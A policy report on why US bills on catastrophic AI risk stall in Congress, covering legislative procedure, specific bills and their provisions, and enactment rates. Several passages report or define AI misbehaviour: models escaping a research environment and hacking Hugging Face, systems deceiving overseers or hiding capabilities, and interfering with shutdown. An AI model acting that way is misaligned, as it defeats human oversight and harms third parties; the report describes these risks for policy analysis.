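# Why US federal bills on catastrophic AI risk stall in Congress

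## How does a bill move through Congress, and where can it stop?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or comparable damage because someone misuses it or people lose control of it. Since 2019, members of the US Congress have introduced many bills on this risk or the related risk of engineered pandemics. Few have become law, and most of those passed as parts of larger acts. The usual explanations are the way Congress divides subjects among committees, the choice of which bill to put a proposal in, a dispute over state AI laws, opposition from party leaders and the White House, and weak organized support. Under most of these explanations, a bill stalls because someone has the power to stop it at a particular stage or because its sponsor lacks the votes to get past that stage.

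### Which bills count

This report covers bills that address mass-casualty misuse of AI (such as help with a biological weapon), loss of human control over AI systems, or engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a deliberately made or altered pathogen. It also covers bills that build the government's capacity to assess these dangers, even if they put no duty on any company. One example is a bill to expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Bills on deepfakes, privacy and employment address other harms and are included only for comparison.

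### Introduction, referral and committee

An imaginary bill, the Frontier Model Testing Act, would require developers to give CAISI access to each new frontier model before release. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and bills often define the term by the amount of computation used in training. CAISI would test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or can evade human control, and the act would authorize $50 million a year for this work. It is a standalone bill, so it must pass both chambers on its own.

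A bill is easy to introduce. Only a member of Congress can do it, but one member is enough, so the number of bills on a subject is weak evidence of support for any of them. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's guide *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a representative submits the text electronically or drops it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. The bill then gets a number that begins with H.R., or with S. if a senator introduced it. Before introducing a bill, sponsors often circulate a "Dear Colleague" letter to recruit cosponsors. An allied senator may also introduce the same text in the Senate so that both copies can advance at once.

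The next step is referral, the assignment of the bill to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. In the House, the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, sends a bill to every committee whose jurisdiction it touches and designates one as primary. In the Senate, a bill almost always goes only to the committee responsible for its predominant subject. If the imaginary act only requires the Commerce Department to run tests, it may go to one House committee. If it also includes criminal penalties and a role for the intelligence agencies, the Judiciary and Intelligence committees, each with its own chair, are likely to get a share of it.

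The committee chair is the first person who can stop a bill, by not taking it up. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones to consider. The committee may hold a hearing on a bill, where invited witnesses from agencies, companies and interest groups speak for and against it. The committee doesn't have to act on the bill after a hearing, and a bill can advance without one.

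The most important committee step is the markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. The chair chooses the text and can replace the sponsor's bill with a new draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor. Bills that stop in committee have therefore seldom been voted down, and it can be hard to establish afterwards why they stopped. If the vote succeeds, the committee reports the bill to its chamber, usually with a written report that contains a cost estimate and the recorded votes. Subcommittees may do much of the earlier work, but only the full committee can report a bill.

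### The House floor

A reported bill goes onto a calendar, a list of bills eligible for floor time, but many never reach the floor. In the House, the leaders of the majority party decide which bills do, and they choose between two main procedures.

Most bills that reach the House floor are considered under suspension of the rules. This procedure allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and passage requires two-thirds of the members voting, or 290 if all 435 vote. It would suit a modest version of the testing act with support in both parties. A contested version would need a special rule, a resolution that sets the time for debate and the amendments that members may offer. The House can then pass the bill by simple majority. The Rules Committee writes special rules. Its majority members outnumber the minority nine to four, and it generally acts on behalf of the majority party's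 leadership.

A Speaker who dislikes the testing act can block it by using neither procedure. House members can get around a Speaker or a committee chair with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures, and majority-party members who sign one are openly defying their own leaders.

### The Senate floor

The Senate majority leader has fewer tools than the Speaker. The quick way to bring up a bill is to ask for unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate can take up any measure this way, whether or not a committee has reported it.

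A senator who intends to object usually warns the party leader beforehand, often by letter, which senators call a hold. The majority leader has no duty to honor a hold but usually does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017), because the objector could otherwise use up scarce floor time with delaying tactics. Unless the bill is a high priority for the leader and a supermajority of senators, the practical course is to set it aside and encourage the two sides to negotiate. Some senators place holds only to get notice before the bill comes up. Others place what scholars call choke holds, which include an explicit threat and are meant to delay or kill the bill.

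For decades holds were secret, even from other senators. Under a disclosure rule adopted in 2007 and tightened in 2011, a senator who sends the leader a written objection is supposed to publish a notice within two session days. Only 34 notices appeared in the 2015–2016 Congress. The Congressional Research Service cautions against counting holds this way, because senators can also object by telephone or in conversation. It is unclear whether the rules cover those objections, so outsiders may never learn who stopped a bill.

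There is some evidence that holds work. *The Politics of Obstruction* (Howard and Roberts, 2015) cites research by C. Lawrence Evans and Daniel Lipinski, who examined the papers of Howard Baker, a former Republican leader in the Senate. They found that a hold significantly lowered a bill's chance of passing the chamber, especially when a member of the majority party had placed it. This evidence covers only 1977–78 and 1981–82 and comes from one leader's files, but the two practices that give a hold its force, unanimous consent and unlimited debate, still exist.

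If a senator objects to the testing act, the majority leader can still move to proceed to it. Senators may debate both that motion and the bill itself without limit, so opponents can filibuster twice, using extended debate, or the threat of it, to prevent a final vote. The Senate can end debate through a vote called cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators must file a motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and at least three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote yes. Up to 30 more hours of consideration then follow. Two rounds of this can take more than a week, and a leader will not give that much time to a bill of middling importance.

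A bill needs only a simple majority for final passage in the Senate, but it has to clear cloture first. The cloture threshold is a share of all senators, not just those present, so an absent senator helps the opponents as much as a "no" vote does. Forty-one senators can stop a bill that 59 support.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold has outlasted pressure from both parties. President Trump wanted Senate Republicans to abolish the legislative filibuster so they could pass a voter ID bill, Roll Call reported in *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), and took up the question. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so most bills will still need at least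 four Republican votes. Changing the rule would take 51 votes, so Democratic leaders can lose no more than five members of their caucus. At least four publicly oppose outright abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026).

### The other chamber, the president and the deadline

Both chambers must pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first chamber's bill unchanged. But if the House passes the testing act and the Senate adds an exemption for small developers, the chambers can send amended versions back and forth until one accepts the other's version. They can also appoint a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both chambers, to write a compromise. Majorities of the House conferees and of the Senate conferees must each approve it. Neither chamber can then amend the compromise, and it may need cloture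 again in the Senate. If the chambers cannot agree, the act fails even though both have passed a version of it.

The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, it becomes law, except in certain cases where Congress has adjourned. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the Congressional Research Service describes successful overrides as rare. A veto threat can stop a bill before it reaches a vote, because leaders have little reason to give floor time to a bill the president has promised to reject. President Trump keeps the veto power until January 2029. With all senators voting, an override takes 67 votes, 11 more than Democrats will have, so even ending the filibuster would not let them pass laws over the president's objection.

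All of this has to happen within one Congress, the two-year period between House elections. A bill that has not become law by the end of that period expires, however far it got, and most bills on any subject end this way. The sponsor can introduce an expired bill again, but it gets a new number and a new referral, and the committee must vote again. Bills still pending from the 119th Congress will lapse by January 3, 2027, when the 120th convenes. A chair or leader who opposes the testing act can therefore stop it by delaying it until then, without having to defeat it in a vote.

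### Permission to spend and money to spend

Even if the president signs the testing act, CAISI will have none of the $50 million until Congress appropriates it. Congress makes funding decisions in two steps. An authorization establishes or continues an agency or program, and a separate appropriation provides the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* describes the authorized amount as guidance to the appropriations committees. Those committees may provide less, or nothing. A duty on developers would still bind them, but the office meant to run the tests might lack the staff.

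The annual spending process consists of 12 regular appropriations bills. Congress once passed them one at a time, but in recent practice it has often combined some or all of them into a single omnibus measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024). A package with only some of the bills may be called a "minibus." Congress last enacted every regular spending bill by the October 1 start of the fiscal year for fiscal 1997, according to an earlier edition of the same paper (Congressional Research Service, 2024). When Congress misses that date, it typically passes a continuing resolution, which provides interim funding. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces ran on a continuing resolution for the entire year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

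### Must-pass bills and how to get onto one

A must-pass bill is one that Congress feels bound to enact, such as the annual spending bills that keep the government operating. Must-pass bills often attract riders, or unrelated policy provisions, according to the Senate's archived glossary entry *"must pass" bill*. A rider on a spending bill often bans the use of funds for some purpose.

The other main must-pass bill is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The NDAA provides no budget authority, so missing a year would not by itself cut off the Pentagon's money, although many of its legal authorities expire with the fiscal year. Much of the pressure to pass it comes from habit. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with a defense authorization. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on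 the bill's structure explains that members frequently use the NDAA to carry legislation from other committees' jurisdictions, partly because it passes so regularly.

The sponsor of the testing act could try to add its text to the NDAA at several stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process describes. The sponsor can persuade the chair of an Armed Services committee or subcommittee to include the text in the draft for markup, or have a committee member offer it as an amendment during markup. In the House, the chair of any other committee with jurisdiction usually has to send a letter waiving that committee's right to a referral. A chair who would never have scheduled a markup of the standalone bill can refuse to send the letter.

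If that fails, the sponsor can offer the text as a floor amendment. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer and has sometimes allowed hundreds, many of which pass in batches. The Senate has sometimes considered more than a hundred amendments, typically under unanimous consent agreements, so one senator's objection can hold up an amendment. The two chambers then negotiate the final text, and negotiators can drop a provision that one chamber passed. The explanatory statement for the final bill lists dropped provisions under the heading "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted."

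A bill that stalls on its own can still become law if its text is added to another bill that passes. The sponsor of the testing act, for example, would not need to find 60 senators for that act alone, because senators vote on the whole package and few will reject a defense bill over a few pages on AI. But the sponsor would need the support of the people who assemble the package, and any of them may ask for a weaker text.

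Budget reconciliation is a procedure for changing spending or revenue, separate from settling differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. In a budget resolution, Congress instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts and leaves the specific changes to them, according to LexisNexis' *Glossary of Terms* (2018). The resulting bill can pass the Senate by simple majority, which makes the procedure attractive to a party with fewer than 60 seats. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Congress could therefore plausibly use reconciliation to fund CAISI, but almost certainly not to require companies to submit their models for testing.

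## Which bills on catastrophic AI risk have been introduced, and what became of them?

Several real bills resemble the imaginary Frontier Model Testing Act. None has become law, and the oldest dates from November 2023. Before then, members of Congress who worried about severe risks from AI mostly asked the government to study those risks.

### The record since 2019

In the 116th Congress (2019–2020), AI bills dealt mainly with research and competition with China. The most relevant here was the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which created a federal research program and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In the 117th Congress (2021–2022), Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters proposed a federal assessment of global catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies. Both bills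 became law as part of defense acts, and neither imposed any duty on AI companies.

The 118th Congress (2023–2024) convened about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the number of bills grew. Some still called for studies. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a 20-member commission to recommend how to regulate AI, and Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd proposed that the health department assess whether AI could help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further and published a framework that would require developers of the most advanced models to get a license from a new oversight body. The framework was a statement of principles, not itself a bill, but within 15 months other senators had introduced two bills that would let the Commerce Department bar a company from deploying an AI system.

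By September 2026, members of the 119th Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills on catastrophic risk became more demanding over time. The main 2025 bill called for mandatory federal testing. Bills introduced in the summer of 2026 covered incident reports and emergency shutdowns, and one introduced that December would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

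The table lists the main bills. Many of the entries for the 119th Congress are based on Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list. As of August 3, 2026, it showed none of these bills past introduction. The only AI law on the list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images published without the subject's consent.

| Congress | Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Committee and furthest recorded stage |
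|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th | National AI Initiative Act (H.R. 6216) | Johnson (D-TX), Lucas (R-OK) | Federal research program; voluntary risk framework | House Science; law inside the fiscal 2021 NDAA |
| 117th | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (S. 4488) | Portman (R-OH), Peters (D-MI) | Federal assessment of catastrophic risks | Senate Homeland Security; law inside the fiscal 2023 NDAA |
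| 118th | Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act (S. 1394, H.R. 2894) | Markey (D-MA), Lieu (D-CA) | Human control over any nuclear launch | Armed Services committees; referral, 2023 |
| 118th | National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) | Lieu (D-CA), Buck (R-CO), Eshoo (D-CA) | Commission to recommend AI rules | House Science; referral, 2023 |
| 118th | AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399) | Markey (D-MA), Budd (R-NC) | Study of AI-aided biological threats | Senate Health; referral, 2023 |
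| 118th | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Thune (R-SD), Klobuchar (D-MN) | Risk assessments and self-certification for certain uses of AI | Senate Commerce; committee approval, July 2024 |
| 118th | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Cantwell (D-WA), Young (R-IN) | Legal basis for the office that is now CAISI | Senate Commerce; committee approval, July 2024 |
| 118th | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Romney (R-UT), Reed (D-RI), Moran (R-KS), King (I-ME), Hassan (D-NH) | Tests before deployment; Commerce may prohibit release | Senate Commerce; referral, December 2024 |
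| 119th | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460, S. 1792) | Obernolte (R-CA), Grassley (R-IA) | Protection for workers who report AI dangers | Introduction, 2025 |
| 119th | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Durbin (D-IL), Hawley (R-MO) | Liability for harm from AI systems | Introduction, 2025 |
| 119th | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Mandatory Energy Department testing program | Senate Commerce; referral, September 2025 |
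| 119th | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (H.R. 9442, S. 4214) | Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY), Sanders (I-VT) | No new AI data centers until Congress requires federal review of AI products, among other conditions | Introduction, 2026 |
| 119th | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Moran (R-TX) | Reports of dangerous activity within seven days | Introduction, June 2026 |
| 119th | Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (H.R. 9914, S. 5105) | Latta (R-OH), Whitesides (D-CA), Schiff (D-CA), Banks (R-IN) | Antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on AI security risks | Introduction, 2026 |
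| 119th | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D-CA), Moran (R-TX) | Ability to shut models down; emergency federal orders | Introduction, July 2026 |
| 119th | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | Safety frameworks, outside assessments, emergency halts | House Energy and Commerce, also House Science; referral, July 2026 |
| 119th | MONITOR Act | Schiff (D-CA) | Government approval before release | Introduction, December 2026 |
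| 119th | SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D-VA), Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT) | Federal tests and safety standards; Commerce may block release | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The SAFE AI Act is the only entry that nobody has introduced. It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment, and no committee can mark it up until a member introduces it. Some proposals are at an even earlier stage. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI in October 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). News coverage often treats frameworks, drafts and bills alike, which makes Congress look closer to legislating than it is.

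### The first bills to bind developers

The Thune-Klobuchar bill of November 2023 sorts AI systems by use, and its strictest duties apply to "critical-impact" systems. These systems make significant decisions in criminal justice, in running critical infrastructure or in collecting biometric data without consent, and pose a serious risk to safety or constitutional rights. As introduced, the bill would require the organization behind such a system to assess its risks before release, send the assessment to the Commerce Department, and self-certify that the system meets the department's testing standards. The department could bar the organization from deploying a critical-impact system after an intentional violation.

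This approach misses much of what worries people about frontier models. The strictest duties would not reach a general-purpose chatbot that could explain how to make a virus more transmissible, because it doesn't run a power grid or decide who gets parole. The bill had broad appeal, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024. It never got a floor vote and expired on January 3, 2025, the day John Thune became majority leader.

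The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, defines its scope by the model instead of its use. It covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train, that people in the United States can use, and that is either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, nuclear and radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities. Every two years, the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to this definition based on what newer models can do.

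The bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have a year to design a test of whether a model increases the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack above "baseline risk," meaning what a person could do without the model. A developer that wanted to deploy a model would run the test itself and send in the results. The under secretary could then open a review, which would have to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

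Developers would also have to follow federal standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and cybersecurity standards to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of very large data centers would have to report the centers' locations.

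The Romney bill has two gaps. The office could require tests only for the five listed kinds of risk, so a model that deceived its developers or resisted shutdown would pass unless it also helped with a weapon or a cyberattack. The bill also prohibits deployment only if the under secretary has already banned the model, and it does not expressly require developers to wait out the 90 days, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

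Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the Congress ended and he retired from the Senate. The Commerce Committee had no realistic opportunity to consider it, so its expiry is weak evidence of how much opposition it would have met.

### Mandatory testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, with 15 months left in the Congress. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but moves the work to the Energy Department, which oversees the national nuclear laboratories. The department would have 90 days to set up a program of standardized, classified testing.

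The tests would cover a much wider set of dangers than those in the Romney bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would have the program gather data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents." These include loss of control, use of AI as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition or the labor market. They also include "scheming," in which a system deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it can do. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system operating beyond its intended scope, which could cover many ordinary software faults.

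Every developer above the threshold would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that refused could not deploy the system. The department would test the system with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, bring in independent assessors where feasible, and give the developer a formal report on the risks.

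The bill gives the department no explicit power to forbid a release based on the test results. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release the system. The bill also does not make clear what a developer must do to "participate," so a court might have to decide. If developers had to wait for the testing to finish, a slow or cautious department could delay a release for months without any formal veto. If they only had to hand over the materials, the public might have the system before the tests were finished.

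The bill leaves the question of a permanent veto to Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight based on the test results, with options such as licensing or a new agency. It would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Superintelligence here means roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could modify itself to escape control. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, praises the sponsors for taking the prospect that seriously. The superintelligence clause has little legal effect, since it only requires the department to write proposals.

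The compute threshold would be hard to change because a new definition proposed by the Energy Secretary would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, and that resolution would face most of the same obstacles as a bill. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The sponsors seem to have seen the problem, since the recommendations to Congress must account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

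The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

### Emergency shutdowns

The next House bills dealt with models already in operation. On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). On July 23, Moran and Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

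The kill switch bill does not require testing before release. It applies to companies that make advanced AI systems available to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A system counts as advanced if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year without having to go back to Congress.

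Each company would need the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop a model from producing output, or shut it down altogether. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident." Four kinds of event qualify:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
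- loss of control, which includes a system getting access to its own weights without permission

If the Homeland Security Secretary determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

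This design avoids the hardest problem in pre-release testing, which is predicting what a model will do, but it lets the government act only after something has gone wrong. Three of the four triggers require no deaths or economic damage, so an order could come before a disaster. However, a model's ability to help with a biological weapon would not be enough for an order. Even a person using such a model to kill thousands might not be enough, because the casualty clause covers only conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and the deaths might count as the user's conduct, not the system's.

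The bill may not have covered the Hugging Face hack, because it covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI's models started in a research environment and ended up in another company's systems, so lawyers could argue about when the testing stopped.

Downloadable models are another difficulty. The Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills count releasing an open-source model as deployment. The kill switch bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar mechanism. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how a company makes its weights available, but a shutdown order still could not recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

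### Approval before release: MONITOR and SAFE

In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called this one of the most promising suggestions and wrote that Congress would have to require it of all companies. On December 3, he announced the introduction of the MONITOR Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The 119th Congress ends a month after that, so the bill will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in January.

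Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, while still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments. The outline called for safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A full discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

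*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two proposals with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, whose original version was part of the dispute over state AI laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues openly favor strong legislation and rate SAFE the strongest of the three.

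MONITOR would create a licensing regime, in which a developer needs an official's approval before it can release an advanced model. The Romney bill would allow release unless an official prohibits it. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff or unsure what the test results mean, because models would then be released under the Romney bill but held back under MONITOR. Holding them back is safer, but it gives officials a way to delay a company they dislike. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

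The two proposals also differ over who does the testing. MONITOR relies on outside bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess developers, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. Outside organizations can probably hire specialists faster than a federal office, but they may depend on the developers for income, as financial auditors do. Government evaluators don't have that conflict of interest, though their number would depend on what Congress appropriates.

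Under SAFE, the evaluators would test a model before the company uses it internally as well as before release. The older Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. If the main worry is a system that escapes or sabotages its developer's research, the danger begins with that internal use. SAFE would also require models to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

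### Penalties and liability

The bills from Romney, from Hawley and Blumenthal, and from Lieu and Moran all rely on government-imposed penalties. The Romney bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day and prison terms of up to 10 years for knowingly deploying a prohibited model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day and no maximum. The Lieu-Moran kill switch bill allows up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

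A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That would be ruinous for a company at the kill switch bill's revenue floor of $500 million but bearable for one that earns tens of billions. For the largest developers, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment might matter more than the fine.

None of these three bills gives victims a new right to sue, but SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke out of a test and hacked an unrelated company, as happened to Hugging Face, that company could presumably seek compensation from the developer. This liability would cover harms that no regulator foresaw and give developers a financial reason to take care even where no standard exists. It would work less well for catastrophes, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

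Other members have proposed changing liability without creating a regulator. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Hawley, would let people and businesses sue developers and deployers in federal court for harm from AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act would instead give certain developers immunity from civil suits if they meet set conditions. Both bills were still at the introduction stage in August 2026, according to Steptoe.

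### Automated AI research

The newest dispute concerns AI systems that do AI research. If each generation of models helps build the next, capabilities could grow too fast for testers and regulators to keep up. The Romney bill does not address this. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to report on "automated AI development capabilities" but would not restrict them.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower 2026 proposal, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

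Beyond tracking, SAFE would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they call SAFE the first bill to address the issue directly.

An authority like this would be difficult to use well. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but there is no agreed unit for growth in capabilities, and a company might not know how capable a model will be until after training it. CAISI would also need to see a company's internal research to know whether people were really overseeing that research, which may be one reason to put evaluators inside the companies.

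### When the duties would begin

The kill switch bill would require rules on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would also have to be set up within 90 days, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Romney bill would allow 180 days to create its office and a year to write the test, the standards and the regulations.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed SAFE in mid-2027, most of its duties would begin around the end of 2028. Until then, the government could stop dangerous models but would lack most of the testing system meant to identify them.

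## Do these bills fail more often than other bills?

No bill on catastrophic AI risk has become law on its own, but the same is true of about 97% of all bills introduced in Congress. The available counts do not clearly show that AI bills fail more often than other bills. They also leave out bills whose text became law as part of another act, which happened to at least three of the bills on catastrophic risk.

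### How many bills become law

| Congress | Bills and joint resolutions introduced | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 11,416 | 443 | 3.9% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 14,342 | 344 | 2.4% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 15,234 | 365 | 2.4% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 16,554 | 274 | 1.7% |

Over all four Congresses, 2.5% of bills became law. The share fell because members introduced more bills while Congress enacted fewer. The 118th Congress, in which the parties split control, passed the fewest laws in decades, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The first three rows of the table use counts from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). For the 118th Congress, bill counts come from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) for the first year and its *Final Resume of Congressional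 Activity* (2026) for the second.

The 119th Congress has also been slow. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 140 of 19,835 measures, or 0.7%, as completed by early November 2026. The final rate for bills will be higher, because that total includes resolutions that cannot become law and Congress often passes many bills in its last weeks.

Of the bills on catastrophic risk in the previous section's table, 17 have been introduced. If each had an average 2.5% chance of passing on its own, the chance that none would pass would be about 65%. Nine of the 17 can still pass until January 3, 2027.

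The average is only a rough guide. The laws of 2023 include one that named a veterans' clinic in Michigan and one that ordered coins for the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. A bill that puts duties on a powerful industry has more opponents than bills like these, so its chance of becoming law was probably below the 2.5% average. But the official count treats the same text introduced in both chambers as two bills, although only one can become law, so the chance per proposal is somewhat higher than the chance per bill.

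### A dataset of 150 AI bills

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin studied 150 AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 for a poster at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and 59.3% stalled in committee. They reported an "action rate" (the number of bills that passed or that Congress declined, divided by the number proposed) of 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for all bills.

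The accompanying paper, *From Proposals to Enactment*, cites the 4.23% figure in its abstract as evidence that the United States lacks legislative action rather than proposals. A 2026 position paper, *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, repeats the figure and describes the data as covering all AI bills from 2017 to 2025.

The figure doesn't follow from the poster's own counts. Three bills passed and Congress declined one, and four out of 150 is 2.7%. The outcomes also add up to 146, not 150:

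- 89 bills stalled in committee
- 26 had no action after introduction
- 14 expired
- 13 stopped on a floor calendar
- 4 passed or were declined

If the total is 150 bills or fewer, only 3 out of 71 and 6 out of 142 round to 4.23%. The first four groups in the list, which are the unfinished bills, add up to 142, so Khan and colleagues may have divided by that number. But they would have needed six final outcomes instead of four to get 4.23%. The percentage may also be left over from an earlier version of the dataset.

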